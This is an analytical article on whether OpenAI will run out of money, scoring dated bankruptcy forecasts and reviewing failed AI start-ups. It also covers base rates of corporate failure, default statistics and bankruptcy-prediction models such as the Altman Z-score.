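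Some writers disagreed at once. Analytics Drift predicted that OpenAI would not go bankrupt "as early as 2024", a checkable forecast that proved correct. Despite its headline, Tech.co's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Could Go Bankrupt by 2024* concluded that, with Microsoft's backing, OpenAI would not declare bankruptcy "any time soon". That was also sensible, but it can't be scored because "soon" sets no deadline.

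### The $5 billion loss

On July 24, 2024, The Information, a technology news site, estimated from internal financial data that OpenAI could lose as much as $5 billion that year. If so, it wrote, the company would "need to raise more cash in the next 12 months or so".

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter highly critical of the AI industry, correctly predicted in late July 2024 that OpenAI would need a funding round about as large as the one it raised that October. In September, Fortune (2024) relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI expected a $5 billion loss, not counting pay in shares. The October round brought in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, nearly double the previous $80 billion. In *OpenAI Is A Bad Business*, Zitron called it the largest venture-backed fundraising ever.

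Other outlets turned the estimate into a prediction of bankruptcy within a day or two. Windows Central published *OpenAI could be on the brink of bankruptcy in under 12 months*, though the article included a social media post by the AI critic Gary Marcus that kept the condition "unless they raise more $". The full headline of ITPro's *OpenAI could go bankrupt in 12 months* added "if it doesn't raise some serious cash", but the text said, with no condition, that OpenAI could be on track for bankruptcy within the year. After the New York Times report, Windows Central rewrote its article as *OpenAI's $3.7 billion in revenue won't save the ChatGPT maker*, and its full headline suggested that new funding might.

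The difference between the two kinds of claim is a matter of simple probability:

P(bankruptcy) = P(no new money) × P(bankruptcy if no new money) + P(new money) × P(bankruptcy despite new money)

Suppose that in July 2024 OpenAI had a 5% chance of raising no money for a year, and that its chance of bankruptcy was 90% if it raised none and 1% if it raised some. Its overall chance of bankruptcy was then 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 5.5%. These inputs are invented, but if a headline leaves out the condition and readers see only "bankrupt in 12 months", they may take the 90% as the overall risk. Almost all the uncertainty was about whether investors would provide money, and the articles included little about that.

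### HSBC's funding gap

By the autumn of 2025 the argument had moved from ChatGPT's daily costs to long-term contracts. OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing capacity, roughly 100 times its revenue for the year. The Economist's *The future of OpenAI in 2026* quoted a venture capitalist who had backed a rival and called OpenAI "the WeWork story on steroids". Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished doubters could bet against the company's shares, which weren't publicly traded, saying "I would love to see them get burned on that". Altman admitted that revenue might fall short if the company couldn't get enough computing capacity.

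In November 2025, analysts at the bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion of financing by 2030, even if its business grew enormously. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*, their main assumptions were that OpenAI's users would grow from 10% to 44% of the world's adults, that its annual revenue would exceed $213 billion in 2030, and that cloud and AI infrastructure would cost it $792 billion between late 2025 and 2030.

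HSBC calculated that the company would use up about $282 billion over the period. Against that it set the money OpenAI could already count on:

- $26 billion from investments promised by the chipmaker Nvidia and from selling shares in AMD, another chipmaker
- $24 billion in credit and equity facilities it had not yet used
- $17.5 billion in cash and similar assets in mid-2025

These add up to $67.5 billion, which leaves a gap of $214.5 billion. That is close to HSBC's $207 billion, and rounding or a small item missing from press summaries may explain the difference.

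The gap depends heavily on one assumption. HSBC expected 10% of users to pay for a subscription by 2030. Lichtenberg reported that OpenAI would gain $194 billion in revenue if 20% paid. That is almost the whole gap, though serving the extra subscribers would also cost money. Since one plausible change could nearly close the gap and a less favourable one could widen it as much, the gap only roughly indicates how much money OpenAI needs and is a poor predictor of whether it will survive.

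HSBC did not present its estimate of OpenAI's funding gap as a forecast that the company would fail. According to PYMNTS's *HSBC Says OpenAI Could Need $207 Billion of New Financing*, the analysts listed new investment, debt and higher revenue as ways to close the gap. They did not know how far OpenAI could adjust its commitments to suit demand or its finances, which they called an "unknown parameter". But they thought its larger partners would probably show some flexibility, since it was better for OpenAI to take less capacity than to run out of cash.

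In September 2026, OpenAI projected that it would use up about $278 billion from 2026 through 2030, close to HSBC's $282 billion. But OpenAI expected revenue of about $350 billion in 2030, rather than HSBC's $213 billion, and correspondingly higher costs. Investors have also filled a good part of the $207 billion gap. On March 31, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion in committed capital, at a valuation of $852 billion. The $122 billion can't simply be subtracted from the gap, because HSBC had already counted some money from Nvidia, one of the investors.

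### Mallaby's 18 months

The clearest forecast of failure came from Sebastian Mallaby, a financial writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *This Is What Convinced Me OpenAI Will Run Out of Money*, published in the New York Times on January 13, 2026, he wrote, "My bet is that over the next 18 months, OpenAI runs out of money."

Mallaby expected AI companies to become very profitable once their models knew users so well that switching to another would be painful. Until then, most people would use free versions and leave if a company charged them or showed irritating ads. Google, Microsoft and Meta could pay for the wait out of their older businesses, but OpenAI could not. It had raised $40 billion in one round in 2025, more than any company had ever raised privately or by going public, and it expected to burn over $40 billion in 2028 alone. Mallaby doubted that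 investors would keep providing such sums, and thought Microsoft, Amazon or another rich company would probably absorb OpenAI.

Mallaby's forecast has an event and a date, July 13, 2027, but it offers only "my bet" instead of a probability. The event also needs a definition. If Microsoft bought OpenAI while it still had a year of cash, the forecast would be literally wrong even though Mallaby's story was largely right. A fair reading would count the forecast as correct if OpenAI went bankrupt, closed or was forced into a sale, with under three months of cash left.

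Headline writers again made the claim more urgent. Tangermann's *Financial Expert Says OpenAI Is on the Verge of Running Out* correctly reported the 18-month forecast, but its headline suggested that a crisis had arrived. Tech Newsday's headline, *OpenAI could run out of money in months, financial expert warns* (2026), was literally accurate but left out the number of months. Tom's Hardware kept the date in its headline, *OpenAI could reportedly run out of cash by mid-2027*.

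Investors had much more money for AI than Mallaby supposed. Eleven weeks after his essay, OpenAI's $122 billion funding round tripled the $40 billion record that he had treated as close to the limit. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November also raised more than $80 billion. Martin Peers's *OpenAI's Fundraising; The (Dismal) IPO Class of 2021* warned at the time that OpenAI's $122 billion consisted of commitments, and that $35 billion of it depended on conditions OpenAI did not publish. But Amazon had paid that $35 billion by August, according to Zitron, whose newsletter collects most of the reported figures on OpenAI's cash.

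Those figures allow a rough test of the deadline. OpenAI had about $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026. It then received $45 billion from Amazon and the Japanese investor SoftBank, spent $7 billion buying back shares, and secured about $11 billion in its autumn round. That makes $122 billion to last the 15.5 months from April 2026 to mid-July 2027. To run out by then, OpenAI would have to burn an average of about $24 billion a quarter. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, less than half that amount.

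OpenAI's cash burn may be higher than that loss, because it may have to pay for some computing capacity well in advance. Zitron estimated its computing bills through the end of 2027 at more than $146 billion, though revenue will cover part of that. Costs could also rise quickly. Still, Mallaby's deadline looks too early unless the burn more than doubles or a large payment falls due at a bad time.

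The best support so far for Mallaby's underlying argument came in the autumn of 2026. On November 2, Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had raised less than half of the $30 billion it wanted. Ten days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited CNBC for the $15 billion figure. In December the Financial Times reported a lower figure, $11 billion, though the two reports may have counted commitments differently. According to Faisal, an adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown interest in the round. Even so, the $1.25 trillion valuation was well above March's $852 billion.

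Mallaby has since repeated the forecast with a later deadline. Prof G Media's *This Is How OpenAI Goes Broke*, an interview recorded after his book came out in March 2026, describes "a real chance" that OpenAI runs out of money within the next 18 months. That puts the new deadline in September 2027 at the earliest. "A real chance" is also weaker than "my bet". Updating a forecast is good practice, but each version needs its own score, because otherwise a forecaster could avoid ever being scored by extending the deadline in each interview.

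After the March round, a viral post gave a similar estimate of 18 months before OpenAI ran out of money. Pidiha pointed out in *OpenAI's $122B Funding Sparks Debate, Raises Questions on AI Sustainability* that OpenAI had never published such an estimate. Spending $122 billion in 18 months would mean burning about $20 billion a quarter, whereas The Information had reported $3.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Zitron thought the $3.7 billion figure was far too low because spending on computing alone had exceeded revenue by $6.4 billion.

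### Dependence on outside money

In August 2026 Zitron made the most detailed case that OpenAI will eventually fail, based on its need to keep finding investors. OpenAI's costs grow with its revenue, so success doesn't reduce its need for money, and each funding round has to be larger than the one before. Few investors can provide that much. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank provided $110 billion of the $122 billion round. By August SoftBank had borrowed $10 billion against its OpenAI shares, Amazon was spending more cash than it brought in, and Nvidia's chief executive had said its $30 billion investment would probably be its last. Zitron argues that OpenAI will eventually owe money to someone who won't accept shares or a promise to pay later.

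The need to raise money repeatedly strengthens Zitron's argument. If OpenAI needs one large round a year for five years and each has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 77%. At 90% each, it is 59%. A company can therefore be very likely to survive the next year and still face a serious risk of failing within five, so several years of survival do little to refute him.

In *OpenAI's doom loop* (December 2, 2026), economics writer Grace Blakeley described how one bad funding round could lead to another. She argued that investors copy one another and turn quickly on companies that look weak, which makes money scarcer and more expensive for those companies and weakens them further. She thought OpenAI "may be at the start" of such a loop.

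But the investors who might refuse OpenAI more money also have strong reasons to provide it. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that serve OpenAI, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle expect huge revenue from its contracts. Zitron himself expected them to put in more money and accept late payment or shares before letting it collapse. Blakeley called this backing perhaps OpenAI's greatest advantage. Amazon's suppliers faced a similar choice in 2001 and kept their terms. OpenAI's spending is also more flexible than its list of commitments suggests, as HSBC noted, because it could train fewer models or delay data centres.

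This reply is convincing about bankruptcy and closure, but less so about whether OpenAI will stay independent. A partner that rescues OpenAI may want control in return, and spending cuts may save the company but make it fall behind the frontier developers. The sceptics therefore have a much stronger case that OpenAI will have to shrink or accept an owner than that ChatGPT will disappear.

Zitron declined to name a date for the collapse, calling that "foolhardy", and conceded that he might have underestimated how long OpenAI could last. Some of his other claims can be checked. He expected OpenAI to need tens of billions of dollars by the end of the year, and in September it began looking for $30 billion. He could not see why anyone would invest at a valuation of about $865 billion, but investors then did so at $1.25 trillion. His estimate that OpenAI must raise $100 billion to $200 billion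 almost every year is roughly two to four times the $56 billion a year in OpenAI's own projections, which assume very fast revenue growth.

Zitron's comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic, whose economics he called "equally-rotten", has held up least well. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was about 3% of its revenue, whereas OpenAI's was about 135%. The theory that all AI developers must lose enormous sums was a reasonable guess before Anthropic published its accounts, but it did not allow for such a difference between the two companies.

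| Date | Claim about OpenAI | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Analytics India Magazine: may go bankrupt without new funding | End of 2024 | New funding came |
| August 2023 | gHacks: "expect" a bankruptcy | End of 2024 | Wrong |
| August 2023 | Analytics Drift: no bankruptcy as early as 2024 | End of 2024 | Correct |
| July 2024 | The Information: could lose $5 billion and would need more cash | About July 2025 | Correct |
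| July 2024 | Windows Central: possibly on the brink of bankruptcy | July 2025 | No bankruptcy |
| October 2025 | Altman: people betting against the shares would lose | None | Impossible to score |
| November 2025 | HSBC: needs $207 billion of new financing | 2030 | Open; investors have since committed over $130 billion |
| January 2026 | Mallaby: runs out of money | July 2027 | Open; looks too early |
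| August 2026 | Zitron: needs another round on the scale of March's | March 2027 | Open; a much smaller round is under way |
| August 2026 | Zitron: runs out of money unless it becomes the most successful company ever | None | Impossible to score |

### The AI companies that did fail or lose their independence

While these arguments about OpenAI went on, several other AI companies got into serious trouble or disappeared into larger ones.

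Builder.ai, a London company that promised to let customers create apps with AI, is the clearest case of an AI company going bankrupt. It had raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. In 2025 it admitted that its sales were only about a quarter of what it had told investors, so any estimate of how long its cash would last based on the earlier figures would have been useless. A lender then seized most of its remaining cash, and the company announced in May that it would enter insolvency proceedings.

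Humane, founded by former Apple employees, raised about $230 million to make a wearable AI device called the AI Pin. Reviewers criticized it harshly when it came out in April 2024. Within weeks Humane was reportedly looking for a buyer at up to $1 billion. In February 2025 the computer maker HP bought most of Humane's assets for $116 million, and the pins stopped working ten days later.

Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, nearly failed. By the spring of 2024 it reportedly owed almost $100 million to cloud companies and other suppliers, and was losing over $30 million a quarter on less than $5 million of revenue. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March. In June new investors put in about $80 million, and the suppliers saved the company by agreeing to forgive its debts. OpenAI's defenders expect OpenAI's partners to do the same.

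Three other developers lost important staff to larger companies and licensed their technology to them, but were not bought. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, which had raised about $1.5 billion to build a chatbot, and paid the company around $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June, and Google made one with Character.AI in August for a reported $2.7 billion. Adept said its original plan would have required a lot of attention to fundraising.

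The tests for failure set out earlier do not cover these deals. Inflection did not go bankrupt or shut down, and Microsoft did not acquire a majority of its votes. A 2023 forecast that Inflection would still be an independent company in 2025 would have been technically correct, even though the company's founders and most of its researchers had gone to work for Microsoft and it had stopped competing to build leading models. Britain's competition authority treated the deal as a merger despite its legal form, and then allowed it. Forecasts about industry structure need a separate test for this outcome, such as whether the company still trains frontier models.

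xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, lost its independence in February 2026, when Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired it in an exchange of shares. xAI had been burning roughly $1 billion a month in 2025. The deal valued it at $250 billion, more than its previous funding round, and Musk controlled both companies, so it was not a forced sale. It came less than three weeks after Mallaby predicted that a richer company would absorb OpenAI. He had described a real danger for developers without an older business behind them, but the first large one to merge into a richer company was xAI.

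| Company | Date | Outcome | Earlier public warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | Microsoft hired most of the staff | None prominent |
| Stability AI | June 2024 | Rescued by investors and creditors | Reports of cash problems from April 2023 |
| Adept | June 2024 | Amazon hired the founders and many staff | None prominent |
| Character.AI | August 2024 | Google hired the founders and some staff | Reports of talks with larger companies in mid-2024 |
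| Humane | February 2025 | Sold most assets and ended its product | Reports of a search for a buyer in May 2024 |
| Builder.ai | May 2025 | Insolvency | Doubts about its technology in 2019 and its sales in early 2025 |
| xAI | February 2026 | Merged into SpaceX | Reports of heavy cash use in 2025 |

Dated public forecasts are hard to find for any of the seven companies. Reporters found useful warning signs, especially at Stability, but they described current problems and seldom gave a deadline or a probability of failure. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal questioned whether Builder.ai, then called Engineer.ai, used as much AI as it claimed, but the company didn't go bankrupt until six years later.

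In August 2023, news outlets in several countries repeated a prediction that OpenAI might go bankrupt by the end of 2024, although Microsoft was backing it with $10 billion. Stability had raised about $100 million the previous autumn, and reporters had already described it as spending its cash quickly. It nearly ran out of money before the end of 2024, but its troubles never drew similar worldwide coverage.

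Attention to OpenAI was partly justified, because a small risk to a service with hundreds of millions of users can deserve more coverage than a large risk to a small company like Stability. But coverage based on how many people a failure would affect is a poor guide to which companies are most likely to fail.

Investors could easily have kept all six of the smaller companies going, but chose not to. Apart from xAI, the companies in the table had together raised about $3 billion before their troubles, less than a quarter of OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

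## How often do companies that burn cash fail?

Builder.ai went bankrupt and Stability AI found rescuers, but a few cases can't show how common each outcome is. Forecasters therefore look for a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a group of comparable past cases, called a reference class. Failure rates range from about 1% a year for companies on American stock exchanges to 26% for the weakest borrowers, partly because the companies differ and partly because researchers count different events as failure.

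### Start-ups and dot-com companies

The failure rate depends heavily on how failure is defined. Shikhar Ghosh of Harvard Business School reported in 2012 on more than 2,000 American companies that had received venture capital, generally at least $1 million, between 2004 and 2010. An estimated 30% to 40% liquidated everything, and their investors lost all their money. About 75% failed to return what investors had put in, and more than 95% fell short of the return they had projected. OpenAI could stay in business for decades and still count as a failure by the second of these measures if the people who bought shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation never got their money back.

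Most people guess that about 90% of dot-com companies failed, according to an article that CIO Index reproduces. The usual source for a much lower figure is *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006), which examined 1,142 of the funding requests that one venture capital fund in the north-eastern United States had received. Removing companies that didn't earn revenue from the internet, and 205 that never had both a website and something to sell, left 788 with complete records. Of these, 48% still offered their original service in 2004.

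That survival rate would be lower under stricter rules. Goldfarb and colleagues counted a company as a survivor if a buyer took it over before any bankruptcy and kept the service going. Counting all 57 such companies as failures would reduce the rate to about 41%, and counting the 205 ideas that never reached the market as failures would reduce it to 38%. However, the researchers tended to record doubtful cases as closed, which lowered the rate.

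VentureBeat's *Only half of bubble era companies out of business* misreported the 48% as the survival rate of companies that had received venture capital. These companies had asked for it, but only about a tenth got it from other funds. The mistake matters less than it might, because Goldfarb and colleagues found that companies with outside investors were no more or less likely to survive than those without. They suggest that investors pushed companies to grow too quickly, which cancelled out the advantage of having more money.

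Investors in internet companies did far worse than the companies themselves. Wang, in a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports that an index of internet stocks fell 93% from its peak to its lowest point. Yet 55% of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for businesses were still active at least two years after the stock market hit bottom in September 2002, according to the CIO Index article. A collapse in AI share prices would therefore be weak evidence that most AI companies were about to close.

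Start-ups valued at over $1 billion look like a closer match for AI developers, but lists of them are a poor basis for estimating how often such companies fail. Companies join the list by succeeding, and a struggling one can stay on it for years because its valuation isn't updated until it raises money again. The reported valuations are also inflated, by an average of 48% over fair value according to Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev's 2020 study of the share terms of 135 such American companies.

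The closest reference class is the leading AI developers themselves, but it is very small. From the start of 2023 to December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI spent a combined total of about ten years as independent companies, and none went bankrupt. Even if each company's risk of bankruptcy had been 26% a year, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing no bankruptcies, so this record rules out only very high rates.

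### Converting one year's risk into five

Studies report risk over different periods, so forecasters need a way to convert between them. The hazard rate is the chance that a company still alive at the start of a period fails during it. If the hazard rate is h every year, the chance of failing within n years is:

Risk over n years = 1 − (1 − h)^n

A company with a 5% chance of failing each year has a 77% chance (0.95^5) of surviving five years, so its five-year risk of failure is about 23%. Adding 5% five times gives 25%, which is slightly too high because a company that fails in the second year can't fail again in the fourth.

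The formula can also convert a failure rate over several years into a yearly one. Goldfarb and colleagues estimated that 47% of the internet companies in their sample had closed within five years of starting. A constant yearly risk of about 12%, or 1 − 0.53^(1/5), would produce that rate.

In practice, the risk of failure is rarely constant, and the best evidence comes from companies that borrow. The rating agency S&P grades borrowers from AAA, the safest, down to D, for those in default. Grades of BB+ or lower are called "speculative grade", and CCC and C are the weakest grades above default. The table shows, for each year, the chance that a borrower that has not yet defaulted will do so. The figures are worldwide averages for 1981 to 2024 from S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025).

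| Years after the starting date | B | CCC or C |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.9% | 26.1% |
| Second | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| Third | 3.8% | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Fifth | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| **All five years** | **15.6%** | **46.5%** |
| All five, if the first year's risk had continued | 13.8% | 78.0% |

The simple formula comes close for B borrowers but is badly wrong for CCC and C borrowers, because the weakest companies fail quickly and many of the others recover. About 13% of CCC and C borrowers rise to a B grade within a year. Similarly, an estimated 25% chance that an AI company will fail next year because a large payment falls due does not imply a 25% chance in each of the following four years.

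Default also covers more than bankruptcy. Nearly 60% of the 145 defaults in 2024 were distressed exchanges, in which a troubled borrower persuades its lenders to accept less than it promised. Ford, the largest defaulter of 2009 with $71 billion of debt, never went bankrupt. If OpenAI made such an exchange, S&P would probably record a default, but the service might continue unchanged for ChatGPT's users.

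Default rates in a single year can be far from the long-run average. The share of B-rated borrowers that defaulted rose from 0.25% in 2007 to 10.9% in 2009. Defaults can also rise in one group of borrowers while falling in another. Among 302 American companies with loans from private funds, a record 9.2% defaulted in 2025, according to Fitch figures in The Star's *US private credit defaults hit record 9.2%* (2026). Most of those that defaulted were small, with earnings of $25 million or less. Yet the number of corporate defaults worldwide fell 19% that year, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*.

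### Companies on the stock market

*In Search of Distress Risk* (Campbell, Hilscher and Szilagyi, 2008) has the broadest figures for listed companies. It covers American companies from 1963 to 2003 and counts a failure when a company went bankrupt, lost its listing for financial reasons, or received a default rating. There were 1,614 failures in about 1.7 million months of company data, or 1.1% a year. The rate was 0.4% in 1996 and 3.7% in 2001, after the dot-com crash.

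This average includes many profitable companies. In the statistical model that Campbell and colleagues fitted to the data, a company that loses 2% of the market value of its assets every quarter has about 1.8 times the failure risk of an otherwise identical company that breaks even. As a rough adjustment, that raises the average company's yearly risk from 1.1% to about 2%. Companies that lose money usually have other weaknesses, such as volatile share prices, so the real rate for companies that burn cash is probably higher.

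OpenAI's losses look small on this scale. Its operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was about 1.1% of the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking from investors. The companies in the study that failed were losing an average of 4.4% a quarter in the month before failure. But OpenAI's valuation could fall just when it needs money. If the valuation fell by 75%, the same loss would be 4.3% of it.

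Campbell and colleagues also don't count acquisitions as failures, though being bought is one of the likelier bad outcomes for an AI developer. A listed company drops out of their data when another company buys it. Their 1.1% rate therefore doesn't measure the chance that OpenAI loses its independence.

### The companies that built telephone networks

Most start-ups fail while they are small. The telecommunications companies of the late 1990s failed after spending billions of dollars on networks, so they look more like AI developers.

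Iridium, a satellite telephone company that Motorola created, spent about $5 billion on a system of 66 satellites. It opened for business in November 1998, attracted a small fraction of the customers it needed, and went bankrupt nine months later. Its investors lost nearly all their money, but new owners bought the system for $25 million and kept it running.

Failures were larger among companies that built fibre-optic networks. Eight well-known companies built large networks in North America between 1998 and 2002. Five of them (360networks, Global Crossing, Metromedia Fiber Network, Williams Communications and WorldCom) went bankrupt in 2001 or 2002, while Broadwing, Level 3 and Qwest did not. The failure rate was 63% over five years, equivalent to about 18% a year.

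That estimate is very rough. With only eight companies, the underlying five-year risk could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 91%, and famous companies may not be typical. WorldCom had also falsified its accounts. But S&P's figures for the whole industry show the same pattern of long periods with few defaults and then a sudden rise. About 1% of telecoms borrowers defaulted in a typical year, and 17.7% did in the worst year.

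Companies that survived the crash remained at risk. CenturyLink, a telephone company now called Lumen, later bought both Qwest and Level 3. Lumen was the largest defaulter S&P recorded in 2024, with $38.7 billion of debt, although it stayed out of bankruptcy.

AI developers resemble these companies in several ways. Both had to commit to huge spending years before they knew how much customers would buy, while their rivals were also adding capacity. Suppliers helped pay for both expansions. Lucent and Nortel lent telephone companies money to buy their equipment, much as Nvidia has invested in OpenAI.

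Winstar's bankruptcy weakens the argument that partners will always rescue OpenAI. Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to businesses, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more money. Lucent had a strong interest in keeping a large customer in business, but it was in serious trouble itself, and partners are least able to help when a crash hits the whole industry.

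The comparison is weaker on financing. The fibre companies borrowed heavily and owed interest whether or not customers appeared. OpenAI has relied mainly on selling shares, which require no payments. It had raised $181.2 billion this way by July 2026, according to *OpenAI*, Rolfes's (2026) analysis for the data company PitchBook. OpenAI also has far more customers than Iridium ever had.

But AI developers are becoming more like the fibre companies as they take on fixed obligations. Rolfes reports that in June 2026 Anthropic arranged $35 billion of borrowing tied to chips. Its $895.4 billion of spending commitments may be as hard to escape as debt if its suppliers refuse to renegotiate. The fibre companies are a better reference class than start-ups for judging whether OpenAI or Anthropic can pay for what it has ordered. They are an even better one for companies that borrow to build data centres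 and rent them to AI developers.

### Models that estimate bankruptcy risk

A reference class gives every company in it the same risk of failure. Statistical models are meant to improve on this by comparing each company's accounts, and sometimes its share price, with those of companies that failed in the past.

The best known is the Z-score, which the economist Edward Altman published in 1968. Altman compared 33 American manufacturers that had gone bankrupt with 33 that had not, and looked for the combination of financial ratios that separated them best:

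Z = 1.2 X₁ + 1.4 X₂ + 3.3 X₃ + 0.6 X₄ + 1.0 X₅

- X₁ is working capital divided by total assets.
- X₂ is retained earnings (all past profits and losses, minus dividends) divided by total assets.
- X₃ is profit before interest and tax divided by total assets.
- X₄ is the market value of the company's shares divided by its total liabilities.
- X₅ is sales divided by total assets.

Altman regarded companies that scored below 1.81 as likely to fail and those that scored above 2.99 as safe, with a grey area in between.

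One year before the bankruptcies, the formula classified 95% of the original companies correctly. Two years before, it classified 83% correctly but identified only 72% of those that went bankrupt. When Altman tried it on new companies, it identified 24 of 25 that went bankrupt but wrongly predicted bankruptcy for 14 of 66 that had lost money and survived. In three later groups of bankrupt companies, the last from the late 1990s, Altman found that it identified between 82% and 94% a year ahead.

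Even with these detection rates, most of the companies the formula flags would survive, because few companies fail in any given year. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 money-losing companies will go bankrupt within a year. With the error rates from Altman's test on new companies, the formula would flag about 19 of the 20, along with about 208 of the 980 survivors. Only about one in twelve flagged companies would go bankrupt.

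A seller of a default-warning model can make it look impressive by leaving out its false alarm rate. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) says its early-warning system detects 83% of defaults a year ahead. If the system also flagged 10% of sound companies, and 3.5% of companies defaulted, about 23% of the companies it flagged would default. If it flagged 30% of sound companies, only about 9% would.

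#### A Z-score for Anthropic

Anthropic is an example of how the Z-score can mislead. The calculation below uses a market value of $1.5 trillion, roughly what the company was worth at the offer price. It annualizes Anthropic's sales and operating loss for the first nine months of 2026, and counts the $104 billion net loss for that period as retained earnings. For illustration, it also assumes round balance-sheet figures of $250 billion in total assets, $150 billion in working capital and $100 billion in liabilities.

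| Ratio | Calculation ($ billion) | Contribution to Z |
|---|---|---|
| Working capital to assets | 1.2 × 150 / 250 | 0.72 |
| Retained earnings to assets | 1.4 × −104 / 250 | −0.58 |
| Operating result to assets | 3.3 × −1.7 / 250 | −0.02 |
| Market value to liabilities | 0.6 × 1,500 / 100 | 9.00 |
| Sales to assets | 1.0 × 44 / 250 | 0.18 |
| **Z-score** | | **9.30** |

A score of 9.3 is far above Altman's safe level, but almost all of it comes from the share price. The other four ratios add up to only 0.3. The formula also leaves out most of Anthropic's future payments for computing capacity, because accountants don't record an order as a liability until the supplier delivers. If the whole $895.4 billion of commitments counted as liabilities, the score would fall to 1.2, in Altman's danger zone. That version is too harsh, since Anthropic would receive computing capacity in return. But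 the score depends so heavily on how the commitments are counted that it is little help in judging Anthropic's risk of failure.

Retained earnings cause a different problem, because a young company has had little time to build up profits and so scores badly on this ratio even if its business is sound. Altman knew this and defended it by arguing that young companies do fail more often. Anthropic's negative retained earnings, though, come mostly from the $94 billion accounting charge, which used no cash and alone lowers the score by about half a point.

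Altman also derived the weights from companies very unlike Anthropic. The bankrupt ones were manufacturers with less than $26 million in assets.

#### Adding time and share prices

In 2001 the economist Tyler Shumway criticized models like Altman's for using only one snapshot of each company. A company may have poor accounts for several years before it fails, and the years it survived are evidence too. Shumway's hazard model uses every year of every company's life to estimate the company's chance of failing in the following year. It combines two accounting measures, profit and debt, with three from the stock market: the company's size, its recent share returns and how much its share price fluctuates.

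Shumway fitted the model to data up to 1983, then tested it by ranking companies from 1984 to 1992 by their risk of bankruptcy. About three quarters of the companies that went bankrupt were in the riskiest tenth. Even so, if 2% of companies fail each year, about 85% of those in the riskiest tenth will survive the year.

Campbell and colleagues extended Shumway's approach with monthly data and more variables, including cash holdings. Their model has this form:

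Probability of failure = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βx))

Here x stands for the company's characteristics, β for the weight on each one, and α for a constant that sets the general level of risk. The formula turns any combination of characteristics into a probability between 0 and 1.

According to these weights, one standard deviation more debt raises an average company's risk of failure by 156%, and one standard deviation more share-price volatility raises it by 64%. The same increase in cash lowers it by only 21%. Runway is therefore one of the weaker signals for forecasting failure, at least among listed companies in general, though forecasters used it to rank dot-com companies by their remaining months of cash.

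The model works much better over short periods. *Predicting Financial Distress and the Performance of Distressed Stocks* (Campbell, Hilscher and Szilagyi, 2011), a later paper with data to 2008, measured how well the model ranked companies by risk of failure. It scored 95.5% for failures in the next month, 86.2% a year ahead and 73.7% three years ahead, where 50% is no better than chance. The researchers compare predicting failure a month ahead to predicting a heart attack when someone is already clutching their chest.

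Those scores probably overstate the model's accuracy, because they come from the same data that Campbell and colleagues used to choose the weights. The five extra years of data barely changed the model's fit, which is reassuring but isn't a test on new cases. The model also predicted too few failures in the 1980s and too many in the 1990s, even though it ranked companies well by risk. *A Bankruptcy Risk Factor* warns that the standard models are decades old and that the risks companies face have probably changed since.

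Credit ratings are a cleaner test, because agencies publish them before anyone knows the outcome. On S&P's own scale, where zero is no better than chance and 100% is a perfect ranking, its ratings have averaged 83% over one year and 72% over five. But ratings can miss sudden collapses. Silicon Valley Bank had a BBB+ rating, well above speculative grade, a year before it failed in March 2023, when depositors withdrew their money within days. An AI developer that depends on its investors' confidence could also go from apparent health to crisis faster than a yearly rating would show.

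### Which reference class fits an AI developer?

Every company belongs to many classes, and failure rates differ between them. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated the problem with an invented case in which living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. We can't tell from these figures whether living there would help or harm an English person with tuberculosis. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and it is hard to resolve for OpenAI.

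In the table below, figures with an asterisk come from the constant-risk formula.

| Reference class | Period | What counts as failure | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All listed American companies | 1963–2003 | Bankruptcy, default or delisting for financial reasons | 1.1% | 6%* |
| Borrowers with a B rating | 1981–2024 | Default | 2.9% | 16% |
| American borrowers from private funds | 2025 | Default | 9.2% | 38%* |
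| Venture-backed start-ups | Funded 2004–2010 | Liquidation with a total loss | Not given | 30–40%, with no time limit |
| Internet companies | Up to 2004 | The service ended | 12%* | 47% |
| Borrowers with a CCC or C rating | 1981–2024 | Default | 26% | 47% |
| Eight builders of fibre networks | 1998–2002 | Bankruptcy | 18%* | 63% |

The five-year figures run from 6% to 63%, and a forecaster could defend using almost any of them for OpenAI. They can get an alarming number by calling it a network builder or a reassuring one by comparing it with listed companies. Averaging the rows would not help much because they measure different events. For example, most of the failed internet companies closed, whereas the bankrupt fibre companies often left working networks to new owners.

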